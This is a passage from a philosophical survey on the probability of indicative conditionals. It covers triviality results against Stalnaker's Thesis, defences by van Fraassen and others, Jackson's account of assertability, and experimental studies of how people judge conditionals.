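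Boylan and Mandelkern sketch a view on which conditionals have no fixed meaning. They tie each conditional to the total evidence of the person who uses it, and require the equation to hold only between that person's probabilities and that person's conditional. When Anna learns that ticket 1 lost, her evidence changes, and so does the proposition she expresses with "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won". The new proposition has probability 0, as the thesis requires, but this doesn't determine the probability of the old one, so line 3 no longer follows. They ask why Alice should have to adjust her conditional probabilities to a conditional that depends on Billy's evidence.

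Van Fraassen answers Lewis's worry about disagreement with an example. Peter tells Paul that he would die if he jumped from here, and Paul denies it, because he would not jump without a safety net. If both added "most probably" to their remarks, each would be expressing his own opinion about how likely something is. They would still plainly disagree, although it would be hard to find one proposition that Peter affirms and Paul denies. So disagreement alone does not establish a shared proposition, at least if conditionals resemble statements of probability in this respect.

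Closure is a stronger premise than it looks. Together with the thesis and a fixed meaning, it implies that for every C compatible with A,

P(A → B|C) = P(B|A and C).

Stalnaker had considered this condition and rejected it. Lines 2 and 3 are the instances where C is B and "not B", respectively.

The Import-Export principle gives another route to the condition, one that doesn't involve learning. "If ticket 3 lost, then if ticket 1 lost, ticket 2 won" seems to mean the same as "if tickets 3 and 1 lost, ticket 2 won". Import-Export generalizes this: "if C, then if A, B" is equivalent to "if C and A, B". If the thesis covers conditionals inside conditionals, the first form has probability P(A → B|C) and the second has probability P(B|A and C), so Import-Export makes these equal and Lewis's lines 2 and 3 follow. A defender who gives up closure must therefore also give up Import-Export or restrict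 the thesis to simple conditionals.

Khoo and Mandelkern, in *Triviality Results and the Relationship between Logical and Natural Languages*, discuss proofs by Branden Fitelson that trace triviality to the Import-Export principle. They could not find a convincing pair of English sentences that violates it. But they argue that the English evidence supports a principle about sentences, which can be valid even if Import-Export is not valid as a law about the propositions that a formal conditional expresses.

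### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Ten years after the first proof, Lewis conceded that he had assumed too much about learning. The proof updates on both B and "not B", but total evidence is highly specific. If B is specific enough to be everything that somebody has just learned, "not B" is usually far too vague to be anyone's total evidence, so the proof may rely on an update that nobody could undergo.

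He therefore replaced the pair B and "not B" with a finite list of mutually exclusive propositions, one for each body of evidence a person might receive at a given time. The proof hardly changes. If C is one of the propositions on the list and A is compatible with all of them, total probability gives one term for each proposition. The thesis makes the term for C equal to P(C) and all the others equal to 0, so P(C|A) = P(C). The lottery can meet this stricter standard if an official is about to announce only whether ticket 1 won, because "ticket 1 won" and "ticket 1 lost" are then exactly the two things Anna might learn about the lottery.

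A more serious objection is that sensible people never conditionalize. Conditionalizing on a proposition makes it certain, and no later conditionalizing can undo that. Anyone who does it permanently rules out having misheard the official, and should be willing to bet against that possibility at any odds. Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent would do this. Such an agent never mistakes the evidence, and if it assigned some probability to mistakes, someone could take its money by selling it insurance against them. But he agreed that ordinary people, who do make mistakes, should stop short of certainty.

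He used a rule due to Richard Jeffrey for them. Under this rule, experience raises the probability of some proposition C by an amount x, without making C certain, and leaves all probabilities given C and given "not C" unchanged. Suppose Anna glimpses the winning ticket in bad light and her probability for ticket 1 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Her probabilities for tickets 2 and 3 are then 1/6 each. Her conditional probability for ticket 1, given that ticket 1 or 2 won, is now 2/3 divided by 5/6, or 4/5.

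The thesis could have held at the start only if some proposition had a probability of 1/2. Suppose that Anna also has opinions about something else, such as a coin toss, which divide the case where ticket 3 won into two equally probable halves, and that the conditional is true in one half and false in the other. It is also true if ticket 1 won and false if ticket 2 won, so its initial probability is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. After the glimpse, its probability is 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4, which is only 1/20 less than the conditional probability, but the equation no longer holds.

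A different choice of proposition would not rescue it. Under Jeffrey's rule the probability of any fixed proposition changes in proportion to x, so its graph is a straight line. The conditional probability is

(1/3 + x) / (2/3 + x/2),

and its graph is a curve that a straight line can meet at no more than two points. The line for the conditional just described meets it at x = 0, before Anna sees anything, and at x = 2/3, where she is certain that ticket 1 won. Everywhere in between, the two values differ. Lewis's general proof turns on the same fact: the equation cannot hold for a whole range of values of x. So a refusal to become certain of anything does not save the thesis, provided that the meaning of the conditional stays fixed.

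### Bradley's preservation condition

Bradley (2000), in *A preservation condition for conditionals*, gave a shorter triviality argument that uses only an extreme case of the equation. If A has positive probability and B has probability 0, then P(B|A) is 0, so the thesis implies that A → B also has probability 0. This consequence, which he called Preservation, is plausible even apart from the thesis. If Anna is sure that ticket 1 lost but thinks that ticket 2 may have won, it would be strange for her to give any credence to "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won".

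Ordinary propositions do not behave like this. In Boylan and Mandelkern's reconstruction, the argument starts from two possible cases. In one, A is true and B is false, as when ticket 2 won. In the other, A → B is true and B is false, as when ticket 3 won and the conditional happens to be true. Someone who divides all her probability between these two cases gives A and A → B positive probability and gives B none, which violates Preservation. The principle can hold for every possible state of belief only if one of the two cases is impossible. Ticket 2 could have won, so the conditional would have to be false whenever ticket 1 lost, and its probability could not exceed 1/3.

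Bradley's argument makes no assumption about how beliefs change. It assumes that a reasonable person could have beliefs confined to those cases, and Boylan and Mandelkern remark that rejecting closure does not obviously help against it. It also assumes that the meaning of A → B is fixed, since it varies the probabilities while keeping the same proposition.

In *Against Preservation*, Mandelkern and Khoo (2018) argue that Preservation is invalid. They think it seems right only because people confuse it with a nearby principle, Local Preservation, which ordinary theories of conditional propositions can satisfy without becoming trivial. If they are right, Bradley's result does not threaten those theories, but it still threatens the unrestricted thesis, which implies Preservation and so is false if Preservation is.

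### Moving one side of the equation

Hájek tried to refute the thesis with weaker assumptions than Lewis's. Lewis's closure assumption covers every proposition with positive probability, but a refutation needs only one legitimate change of belief after which the equation fails. In *Triviality on the Cheap?* (1994), Hájek looked for changes of belief that alter only one side of the equation, so that if the two sides were equal before, they are unequal afterwards.

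Boylan and Mandelkern give an argument that follows this pattern. Suppose Anna learns "A, or else A → B", which rules out only the cases where A and the conditional are both false. All the cases where A is true remain, with the same relative weights, so P(B|A) stays the same. All the cases where the conditional is true also remain, but some where it is false are eliminated, so P(A → B) must rise. In the divided lottery, Anna eliminates the half of the ticket-3 case where the conditional is false. The conditional probability remains 1/2, while the probability of the conditional rises from 1/2 to 3/5.

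This calculation assumes very little about "if", but it is hard to imagine how Anna could learn this proposition and nothing more. An official might announce that ticket 1 or 2 won, or might announce that ticket 3 won, but would not announce that either ticket 1 or 2 won or, if one of them did, ticket 1 did. Lewis conceded that not every proposition could be someone's total evidence, and anyone who takes that concession seriously can object to the use of this one.

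### Bold and moderate rules

Hájek's *Triviality Pursuit* (2011) avoids that objection because the proposition learned in its central argument is ordinary. It also drops the assumption that people learn by conditionalizing. Hájek assumes only that their rule for revising beliefs is bold and moderate. As Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz define these terms, a rule is bold if a person who learns E ends up certain of E. It is moderate if any X that entails E and has positive probability before the person learns E still has positive probability afterward.

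Hájek defends moderation by arguing that if X entails E, then E is evidence for X, and it would be perverse to respond to evidence for a proposition by dismissing the proposition altogether. Conditionalization is both bold and moderate. According to Hájek, so are several other rules, including imaging, which moves the probability of each world that the evidence excludes to the most similar world that the evidence allows.

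The proof starts from a function P that satisfies the thesis and gives a positive probability to each of "A and B", "A and not B" and "not A".

1. By the thesis, P(A → B) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Since P(A) is less than 1, this is greater than P(A and B).
2. Some of the probability of A → B must therefore lie outside "A and B". In other words, "A → B, but not both A and B" has positive probability.
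3. Now the person learns "not both A and B". The proposition in line 2 entails this, so by moderation it keeps some probability. Hence A → B does too.
4. By boldness, "A and B" now has a probability of 0. "A and not B" also entails what the person learned, so by moderation it keeps some probability, and A does too. The conditional probability of B given A is therefore defined, and it is 0.

The conditional has positive probability, but the conditional probability is zero. In the lottery, "not both A and B" is "ticket 1 lost", which an official could well announce. If Anna conditionalizes on it, the probability that ticket 2 won becomes 1/2, and each half of the ticket-3 case gets 1/4. She then gives a probability of 1/4 to "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won", even though she knows that ticket 1 lost.

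The table compares the three changes of belief in the divided lottery, including the glimpse in bad light.

| | At first | Ticket 1 raised to 2/3 | Learned "A, or else A → B" | Learned "ticket 1 lost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 won | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Ticket 2 won | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Ticket 3 won, conditional true | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| Ticket 3 won, conditional false | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/4 |
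| Probability of the conditional | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1/4 |
| Conditional probability | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0 |

Boylan and Mandelkern trace the explanation for the equation's fragility to the 1970s. If, wherever A is true, A → B is true exactly when B is, then P(B|A) is the same as P(A → B|A), and the thesis amounts to the claim that the conditional is probabilistically independent of its antecedent. In the first column of the table, the conditional is true in half of the cases where A is true and in half of those where A is false. Most information about the lottery destroys this independence. For example, learning that ticket 1 lost removes all the A-cases in which the conditional was true and no other cases. Stalnaker pointed out in a letter to van Fraassen that once we see the thesis this way, it is no longer clear why it should hold in general.

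Someone determined to satisfy the thesis at all times gives "ticket 1 lost" a probability of 2/3 but cannot learn it by any bold and moderate rule. Hájek, who drew this consequence, called such propositions "Moore propositions", a term he borrowed from van Fraassen. The name recalls G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "it is snowing and I do not believe that it is snowing", which can be true although nobody could sensibly believe them. But Moore's sentence is peculiar because it describes the speaker's own beliefs, whereas "ticket 1 lost" does not, and Anna could find out that it is true by asking.

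### Giving up closure

Some defenders of the equation accept that it is incompatible with closure, and give up closure. Lewis had already answered this response from Wayne Davis, who argued that closure has to go because Adams' Thesis is compelling and the equation would explain it. Lewis replied that the failure of the equation removes only one explanation of Adams' Thesis, and that he had others. This is a fair reply to Davis, but it will not persuade someone who believes the equation because of examples like the lottery and the cards.

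Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that Lewis-style triviality proofs rely on too strong an idea of what a requirement of rationality is, and that Lewis later abandoned that idea in other contexts. Some requirements do have exceptions. For instance, Lewis's later principle that beliefs should match known chances does not apply to people who already have information about the outcome. But a defender who limits the thesis in this way should be able to say when it stops applying, and it would be disappointing if it did so whenever somebody learned which ticket had lost.

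Van Fraassen offers the most developed defence, and he illustrates the failure of closure with his conditional about a fair die, "if the outcome is two or six, then it is six" (A → B). Consider the statement that A is false and A → B is also false. The probability that A is false is 4/6, and by the thesis the probability that A → B is false is 3/6. These add up to 7/6, so the whole statement has a probability of at least 1/6. But van Fraassen argues that nobody who respects the thesis could be certain of it, because they would then be certain that A is false, which leaves P(B|A) undefined and so provides no basis for giving A → B a probability of 0.

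This argument needs an assumption beyond the thesis as most authors state it. The usual version applies only when A has positive probability, so it allows a conditional with an impossible antecedent to have a probability of 0. Van Fraassen adds the convention that such conditionals have a probability of 1, and the statement then cannot be certain. His conclusion holds even without the convention, because in Hájek's example the equation fails while A is still possible.

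It is easier to accept that someone could learn "Ticket 1 lost", which does not mention conditionals, than that someone could learn van Fraassen's statement. That statement contains a denied conditional, and one could well believe that there is something odd about learning it. Also, unlike van Fraassen's statement, "Ticket 1 lost" can be certain for someone who satisfies the thesis. A person who gives it a probability of 1 from the outset, and gives the conditional a probability of 0, satisfies the equation. The problem arises only if Anna has to reach these probabilities from her earlier beliefs while the conditional stays fixed.

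### More than one kind of validity

Van Fraassen thinks the loss of closure is more than a drawback, because it explains something about inference. One might call an inference valid if certainty in the premise always brings certainty in the conclusion, or if the conclusion is never less probable than the premise. Adams' probabilistic notion of validity requires the latter of an inference with one premise. The two standards agree when the reasonable functions are closed under conditionalization. If some function makes the premise more probable than the conclusion, then it gives positive probability to "the premise is true and the conclusion false". Conditionalizing on that proposition produces a function for which the premise is certain and the conclusion has probability 0, so the inference does not preserve certainty either.

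If the thesis is true, an inference can meet one standard and fail another. Consider the inference from "ticket 1 or ticket 3 won" to "if ticket 3 lost, ticket 1 won". Anyone who is certain of the premise, and thinks that ticket 3 may have lost, must be certain of the conclusion. But before the result is known, the premise has a probability of 2/3 and the conclusion only 1/2. Van Fraassen concludes that a language with conditionals has, in effect, more than one logic.

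This fits the way people treat such inferences. The move from "Peter is either in France or in Italy" to "if he is not in France, he is in Italy" seems irresistible, but only as long as one is confident that those are the options. Someone who accepts the disjunction only because they are nearly sure that Peter is in France should not infer the conditional. The separation of the two standards therefore supports the thesis, although Stalnaker later explained the example without the thesis, by appealing to the conditions under which people assert disjunctions.

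Van Fraassen's other defence is that conditionals are not the real source of the trouble, since he finds the same failure wherever people assign probabilities to probabilities. Suppose Anna is about to throw a die that she knows to be fair. The statement "the six won't come up, but there is some chance that it will" contains no conditional and has probability 5/6. If she conditionalizes on it, she becomes certain that there will be no six and also certain that a six has some chance. This violates a rule van Fraassen calls Minimal Harmony, according to which anyone who is certain that an event has some chance must give the event some probability. So closure fails here as well.

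The comparison between conditionals and statements about chance is a good one, but it may support a different conclusion. Suppose that the die has landed and Anna sees a four. She is certain that there was no six and remains certain that a six had a chance of 1/6 before the throw. She has conditionalized correctly. To keep Minimal Harmony, we have to read "chance" as the chance at the present moment, which was 1/6 and is now 0. Her sentence "a six has some chance" then expresses a different proposition than it did before the throw. If conditionals are like statements about chance, we should expect the same of them, so we should keep conditionalization and reject the premise that the conditional has a fixed meaning. Van Fraassen also doubts that the meaning is fixed, so this point refines his position more than it challenges it. In correspondence that van Fraassen reports, Hájek regards the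 loss of closure as a major objection to the thesis.

Van Fraassen also disputes that Hájek's 2011 argument is more general than Lewis's. He says symmetry arguments establish that any bold rule whose result depends only on the old probabilities and the evidence is conditionalization. Moderation would then add nothing, and Hájek would in effect have assumed closure.

The restriction to old probabilities and evidence is important because imaging also depends on which worlds are most similar to which. Suppose that the world where ticket 1 won most resembles the world where ticket 2 won. When Anna learns that ticket 1 lost, imaging moves all of ticket 1's probability to ticket 2, which rises to 2/3, while the two halves of the ticket-3 case stay at 1/6 each. Conditionalization would have given 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The rule is bold and moderate, and the thesis fails again, since the probability of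 the conditional is 1/6 and the conditional probability is 0. Hájek's argument therefore applies to more than conditionalization. Even if it did not, it would improve on Lewis's in one respect, because it needs only one update, on the kind of proposition people learn every day.

### Alice, Bob and a sure loss

Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz think that the fault lies with Hájek's updates. Being bold and moderate, they argue, may be enough for an update of beliefs about tickets and dice, but not when some of the beliefs are about conditionals. They propose, as a minimal condition on the meaning of "if", that "if A, B" is impossible when A is possible and B is impossible. The probabilistic version of this condition is Bradley's Preservation. After Hájek's update, Anna treats A as possible and B as excluded but gives A → B a positive probability, so by this standard she misuses the word "if". The fact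 that her new beliefs also violate the thesis is then no argument against it.

To support this, they compare two people who start with the same beliefs about a die and then learn that the outcome was not a six. Their example carries over to the lottery. Bob conditionalizes on "ticket 1 lost" in the full space, including the part that represents conditionals, and gives "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" a probability of 1/4. Alice first updates her beliefs about the tickets alone and then constructs a new space to represent conditionals, in which the same conditional has a probability of 0. Her method is not moderate, because "the conditional is true and ticket 1 lost" entails what she learned and had a probability of 1/6, but now has a probability of 0.

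Bob can also lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bet on a conditional is a conditional bet, which is off if A is false. Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that ticket 1 or 2 won, so he will pay 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if one of them did. He will also pay 25 cents each for three one-dollar bets on the conditional. If ticket 3 won, he loses 50 cents on the first bet and gets his money back on the others. If ticket 2 won, he gains 50 cents on the first bet and loses 75 cents on the others. He knows ticket 1 lost, so he is certain to lose at least 25 cents.

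Bob's sure loss depends on the rule for settling the bets. The fair price of a conditional bet is the conditional probability, whereas Bob's 1/4 is the probability of a proposition that is true in one half of the ticket-3 case. If the bookmaker sold him bets on that proposition, they would pay out in that half, and Bob would have no sure loss. He makes a mistake only if he pays the price of one kind of bet for the other. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether a bet on the sentence "if A, B" is a conditional bet or a bet on a proposition.

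People do not always treat such bets as off, either. Boylan and Mandelkern imagine that Ginger draws a coin from an urn containing some double-headed coins, and somebody has bet that the coin will land heads if she flips it. She draws a double-headed coin but does not flip it. The bettor could reasonably claim to have won. With bets of that kind, the price of a conditional may differ from the conditional probability without exposing anyone to a sure loss.

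The remaining condition, on meaning, does not depend on bets. Van Fraassen objects that it needs an independent argument. It follows from the thesis, but someone who does not already accept the thesis can easily describe models in which it fails. On an account like Stalnaker's, the antecedent may select a world to which the believer gives no probability. When Anna learns that ticket 1 lost, this does not change which worlds are selected. In some of the cases where ticket 3 won, the selected world where ticket 1 or 2 won may therefore still be one where ticket 1 won. The conditional "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" then keeps some probability although its consequent has none.

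This is correct as a description of such models, but Bob's 1/4 still sounds wrong as a judgment about English indicatives, and ordinary usage supports Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz. "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 might be the one" is a bizarre thing to say just after hearing that ticket 1 lost. But Bradley's argument shows that if the conditional expresses one fixed, non-trivial proposition, it cannot satisfy their condition for every state of belief. The change in Anna's beliefs from the announcement is enough to cause a conflict.

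Alice is not a counterexample to Hájek's theorem because she does not keep the proposition fixed. The theorem is about a single operation that takes A and B to the same proposition before and after the revision, but Alice builds a new space after each discovery and uses it to interpret the conditional. Like Boylan and Mandelkern's proposal, her procedure makes "if" depend on the speaker's evidence, and it has the same drawback. The proposition to which she gave a probability of 1/2 before the announcement still exists, and its probability is now 1/4 if she conditionalizes on the news, but she can no longer express it with the sentence "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won".

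## Assertability, and what people judge

The proofs by Lewis and Hájek concern the probability that a conditional is true. A philosopher can therefore keep the value 1/2 for "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" by saying that it measures something else, such as how assertable the sentence is. Stalnaker's Thesis is then false, but Adams' Thesis may still be true.

This retreat requires restricting Adams' Thesis. Liu and Wang (2013), in *From 3-Valued Semantics, Adams' Thesis Rises*, point out that if the thesis covered conditionals of any complexity, one could repeat Lewis's reasoning with assertability in place of probability and conclude that a conditional is exactly as assertable as its consequent is probable. Limiting the thesis to simple conditionals blocks the derivation. The retreat also requires an account of assertability that is more than a new name for the conditional probability.

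### Jackson on robustness

Jackson gave an account of assertability to defend the material conditional, which can be very probable even when nobody would assert the corresponding "if" sentence. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets, the material reading of "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" is false only if ticket 2 won. Its probability is therefore 99/100, but it would be foolish to assert the sentence.

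Defenders of the material conditional usually explained this by a conversational rule that speakers should assert a stronger statement instead of a weaker one if it is almost as probable. Someone who is 98 per cent sure that tickets 1 and 2 both lost should say so. Jackson thinks the rule gives wrong results. "If the sun goes out of existence in ten minutes, the earth will be plunged into darkness in about eighteen" is a perfectly good remark, although the speaker could have made the stronger and equally safe remark that the sun will not go out of existence. The rule also doesn't explain differences between equally strong statements. "The sun will come up tomorrow, but if it doesn't, it won't matter" is absurd, but it becomes sensible if we replace "it won't matter" with "that will be the end of the world". On the material reading, both versions are equivalent to "the sun will come up tomorrow".

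Jackson's own explanation uses a property he calls robustness. A statement S is robust with respect to information I if P(S) and P(S|I) are both high and close together. Suppose a newspaper reports the winner of a horse race, but the name is so blurred that only its initial H is legible. Hyperion and Hydrogen are the only runners with that initial, and Hydrogen is hopeless. A reader can reasonably say "either Hyperion or Hydrogen won", even though "Hyperion won" is stronger and nearly as probable. If the name had been legible, the same disjunction would have been misleading. The reader of the blurred name, unlike the reader of a legible one, would still believe the disjunction after learning that Hyperion had lost.

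According to Jackson, "if" signals that the material conditional is robust with respect to its antecedent. The signal does not affect truth conditions, much as "but" signals a contrast although "A but B" is true whenever "A and B" is. It is useful because hearers want to be able to infer B when they discover A. In the hundred-ticket lottery they could not infer B, because the probability of the material conditional would drop from 99/100 to 1/2 once they learned that ticket 1 or 2 had won.

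Adams' Thesis is supposed to follow from two facts about probability:

P(not A, or B|A) = P(B|A), and P(not A, or B) ≥ P(B|A).

If P(B|A) is high, the material conditional is both probable and robust, and if P(B|A) is low, it is not robust. This explains why assertable conditionals have high conditional probabilities. It is less clear that it explains why the degree of assertability should equal the conditional probability. Jackson describes assertability as the product of probability and robustness, but in the three-ticket lottery these are 2/3 and 1/2, so their product is 1/3. To get 1/2, one has to assume that the lower factor alone fixes the degree of assertability.

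The theory handles pairs of opposed conditionals well. Given one body of evidence, P(B|A) and P(not B|A) cannot both be high, so nobody should assert both "if A, B" and "if A, not B". But two people with different evidence may assert one each. Harry says that if Fred went to the concert, he went by car, because there was a transport strike. George says that if Fred went, he did not go by car, because Fred objects to cars on principle. They conclude that Fred did not go, which follows if both statements are true material conditionals.

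### Hájek's case against Adams' Thesis

The usual formula for Adams' Thesis, As(A → B) = P(B|A), leaves open what "As" stands for. Hájek considers assertibility (his spelling), acceptability and "assentability". A full statement of the thesis must also specify whether it covers all conditionals or only simple ones, and whether the two numbers must be equal or only rise and fall together. According to Liu and Wang, Hájek regards Jackson's version, which equates assertibility with conditional probability, as the best case for the thesis.

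Hájek set out to rebut the arguments for the thesis. Some of the best known come from Jackson's book *Conditionals* (1987), where he appeals to the number of philosophers who find the thesis intuitive and to a survey of cases, claiming that whenever a conditional is highly assertible, its consequent is highly probable given its antecedent. Such cases are weak evidence for an equation, because many other quantities, such as the square of P(B|A), are also close to 1 whenever P(B|A) is.

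Jackson also observed that as "if A, B" becomes more assertible, "if A, not B" becomes less so. This again holds of any quantity that increases with the conditional probability. Evidence that the two assertibilities add up to 1 would support the equation, but the lottery suggests that they don't. "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" does not seem half assertible, since somebody who has no idea which ticket won should not assert it at all.

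Another argument for the thesis is that it explains why some inferences are good, such as the one from "someone shot Lincoln" to "if Booth did not shoot Lincoln, someone else did". Adams notes that anyone certain that someone shot Lincoln must find "Booth is innocent" and "the killer was somebody else" equally probable. But *Probability and Assertion* explains the inference without probabilities, since "someone shot Lincoln" and "Booth did not shoot Lincoln" together entail that someone else did.

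Hájek's new argument against the thesis reuses his counting theorem. If assertibility always equals conditional probability, it must come in more degrees than probability does. Hájek thinks this implausible and says that probability surely comes in more degrees than assertibility. Restricting the thesis to simple conditionals does not help, because the theorem already concerns only ordinary propositions A and B. Liu and Wang report that Hájek does not consider the argument decisive, but he "would find it surprising if assertibilities of simple indicative conditionals could keep up".

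### Can assertability be finer than probability?

The premise is natural when one starts with sentences that don't contain "if". For these, many philosophers accept what Carter, in *Degrees of Assertability*, calls Probabilism, the thesis that a proposition's probability determines its degree of assertability. If they are right, assertability cannot have more values than probability. It may well have fewer, because a speaker may treat all propositions in which their confidence falls below some level as equally unfit to assert.

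Jackson's theory, however, makes the assertability of a conditional depend on two probabilities, so assertability can take more values than either probability alone. In the three-ticket lottery, the following sentences are equally probable when "if" is read as the material conditional, but their conditional probabilities differ.

| Sentence | Probability of the material conditional | Conditional probability |
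|---|---|---|
| If ticket 1 won, ticket 2 won | 2/3 | 0 |
| If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| If one of the three tickets won, ticket 1 or 2 won | 2/3 | 2/3 |

So assertability can coherently be finer-grained than probability, but it is harder to believe that speakers make all the distinctions the thesis requires. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets, probabilities can take 101 values and conditional probabilities 3,045, and assertability hardly comes in 3,045 degrees. A defender could reply that nobody has 101 degrees of confidence either, and that both numbers are idealizations. But betting gives us a standard measure of confidence, and we need a similar measure of assertability before it makes sense to idealize it.

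Liu and Wang propose identifying the assertability of a conditional with its fair betting quotient, which is the highest price a rational person would pay for the bet, as a fraction of the prize. For a simple conditional, "if A, then B", the bet is a conditional bet, so the quotient is P(B|A). Unlike an ordinary bet, a conditional bet can end in a refund as well as a win or a loss, and they argue that this third outcome is why assertability takes extra values.

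This explains where the extra values come from, but not why a betting price should measure fitness for assertion. A bet that a particular ticket in a million-ticket lottery has lost is worth almost its full payout, yet many people would hesitate to assert outright, before the result is announced, that the ticket has lost. If Liu and Wang use "assertability" only as a name for the betting quotient, their thesis is true but not very informative about assertion.

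Hájek extends his argument to acceptability, where it is less convincing. Berto and Özgün, in *Indicative Conditionals*, distinguish acceptance, a state of mind, from assertion, the act that expresses it. Accepting a conditional to some degree might just be having that degree of confidence in B on the supposition that A. Anna, who has four different degrees of confidence in propositions about the three tickets, unsurprisingly already has five under suppositions. But the thesis then comes close to a definition, whereas Hájek's target is a notion with some content of its own that still matches the conditional probability in every case. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, reports Hájek's view that any plausible notion of acceptability will share the features of probability that make it vulnerable. A defender who takes acceptance to be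 confidence under a supposition can deny this, since the supposition changes with the antecedent.

### How probable do people say it is?

Philosophers long relied on their own judgments about examples, but since 2003 psychologists have run experiments on other people's judgments. *The probability of conditionals* (López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird, 2021) reviews these experiments.

Girotto and Johnson-Laird (2004) used a problem with the same structure as the three-ticket lottery. Three cards, a 3, a 6 and an 8, lie face down, and Paolo takes two of them at random. Vittorio says that if Paolo has the 8, then he has the 3. Of the three equally likely pairs, one makes both the antecedent and the consequent true, and another makes only the antecedent true. When asked for the probability that Vittorio's assertion was true, 42 per cent of participants gave the conditional probability, 1/2,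 and 50 per cent gave the probability of the conjunction, 1/3.

The experimenters mentioned truth because of how people interpreted the question without it. When asked "what's the probability that if Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3?", people who thought aloud turned this into "if Paolo has the 8, what's the probability that he has the 3?", which asks for the conditional probability. Experiments that don't mention truth may therefore overstate the support for Stalnaker's Thesis.

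Two slightly earlier studies used packs of cards with known frequencies. Evans, Handley and Over described a pack with 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds, and asked about "if the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it". Oberauer and Wilhelm used lettered cards and the sentence "if a card has an A then it is red". In one of their four conditions, 900 cards had a red A, 100 had an A in another colour, and half of the 1,000 cards with other letters were red.

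| Experiment | Conditional probability | Conjunction | Material conditional | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | 1/5 | 1/37 | 33/37 | Some people followed the conditional probability, others the conjunction |
| Oberauer and Wilhelm | 9/10 | 9/20 | 19/20 | 52% of adults and 23% of adolescents gave the conditional probability |
| Girotto and Johnson-Laird | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 42% gave the conditional probability, 50% the conjunction |

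Oberauer and Wilhelm asked about a random sample of ten cards, because a hundred exceptions make the sentence plainly false of the whole pack. This made the question ambiguous, and anyone who took it to be whether the sample would contain no exceptions should have answered about 0.6, since each card had a 5 per cent chance of being an exception. The low figure for adolescents may partly reflect this misunderstanding.

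López-Astorga and colleagues conclude that people's estimates of the probability of "if A, B" rarely match the probability of the material conditional. The main alternative to the conditional probability in people's answers is the probability of the conjunction "A and B", which no philosopher in this dispute proposes as the meaning of "if". López-Astorga and colleagues explain the conjunctive answer using Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models. According to the theory, people first picture only the case in which A and B are both true, and estimate how probable it is. If they reflect further, they also picture the case in which A is true and B false, and work out what proportion of the A-cases are B-cases. On this account, the conjunctive answer is a mistake and the conditional probability is correct.

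A dice experiment by Fugard and colleagues (2011) fits this explanation. People gave conjunctive answers faster than conditional ones, and the share who gave the conditional probability rose from about 40 per cent at the start to about 80 per cent at the end. López-Astorga and colleagues infer that the participants acquired the conditional interpretation during the experiment. It seems just as likely that they understood "if" all along and needed practice with the arithmetic. The theory's defenders also acknowledge that it does not predict which people will stop at the first picture.

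For one-off events, where no frequencies are available, the conditional probability fits people's judgments somewhat better. Singmann and colleagues asked about sentences such as "if Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". Over three trials, people's estimates were closer to their own conditional probabilities on an average of 1.9 trials and to the probability of the conjunction on 1.1.

But estimates about such events are often incoherent. Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2019) asked people for the probability that a conditional was true together with each of the four combinations of truth values for A and B. These four probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. In one experiment the average answers were 80, 64, 35 and 28 per cent, which add up to 207. The last figure is for the conditional together with "A and not B", a combination that should be impossible on almost any theory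 of "if". People who answer like this are probably not estimating joint probabilities, so inferring a theory of truth conditions from their answers would be rash.

### Acceptability turns out to fit worse

Igor Douven and Sara Verbrugge ran the first test of Adams' Thesis itself, as opposed to Stalnaker's, in 2010. They gave one group thirty short contexts and asked how acceptable a conditional was in each. A different group read the same contexts and judged how probable the consequent was, supposing the antecedent. The conditionals were of three kinds. In deductive conditionals the consequent follows logically from the antecedent and background assumptions, in inductive ones it is a generalization from experience, and in abductive ones it explains the antecedent.

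The ratings did not match, even approximately. Sikorski lists four weaker theses that Douven and Verbrugge also tested: that the two ratings are roughly equal, that both are high, middling or low together, that they are highly correlated, and that they are at least moderately correlated. Only the last held for all three kinds of conditional. The fit was best for deductive conditionals, where the correlation was high, and worst for inductive ones. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, so the experiment does not show how far any individual's acceptance departs from their own conditional probability. But it is difficult to see how an exact equation could hold given these results.

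Another of their experiments asked how probable the conditionals were, and these judgments differed significantly from the judgments of acceptability. This makes the move from probability to assertability harder to defend, because Stalnaker's Thesis has more support than Adams' Thesis as a description of what people say. Da Silva concludes only that probabilistic accounts of acceptability need adjusting rather than abandoning.

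### Must the antecedent be relevant?

The adjustment that most authors favour is a requirement of relevance. Berto and Özgün compare two conditionals about a fair coin:

- If Brexit causes a recession, there will be some heads in the first 100 tosses.
- If there are some heads in the first 10 tosses, there will be some heads in the first 100 tosses.

The consequent is practically certain given either antecedent, but only the sentence about the first 10 tosses is acceptable. Douven proposes that a conditional is acceptable if P(B|A) is above some threshold and higher than P(B). A recession does not affect the coin, so the Brexit sentence does not meet the second condition. In 2012 Douven and Verbrugge found that this rule predicted people's judgments better than a threshold for P(B|A) alone.

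Under this rule, modus ponens, the inference from A and "if A, B" to B, does not preserve acceptability. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, P(A) and P(B|A) are both 0.8, and B never happens without A. Then A and "if A, B" are both acceptable, but B is not, because its probability is only 0.64. Berto and Özgün count this against Douven, and mention that over 97 per cent of people endorse the inference in experiments. The problem comes from the threshold, though, and would remain without the relevance requirement.

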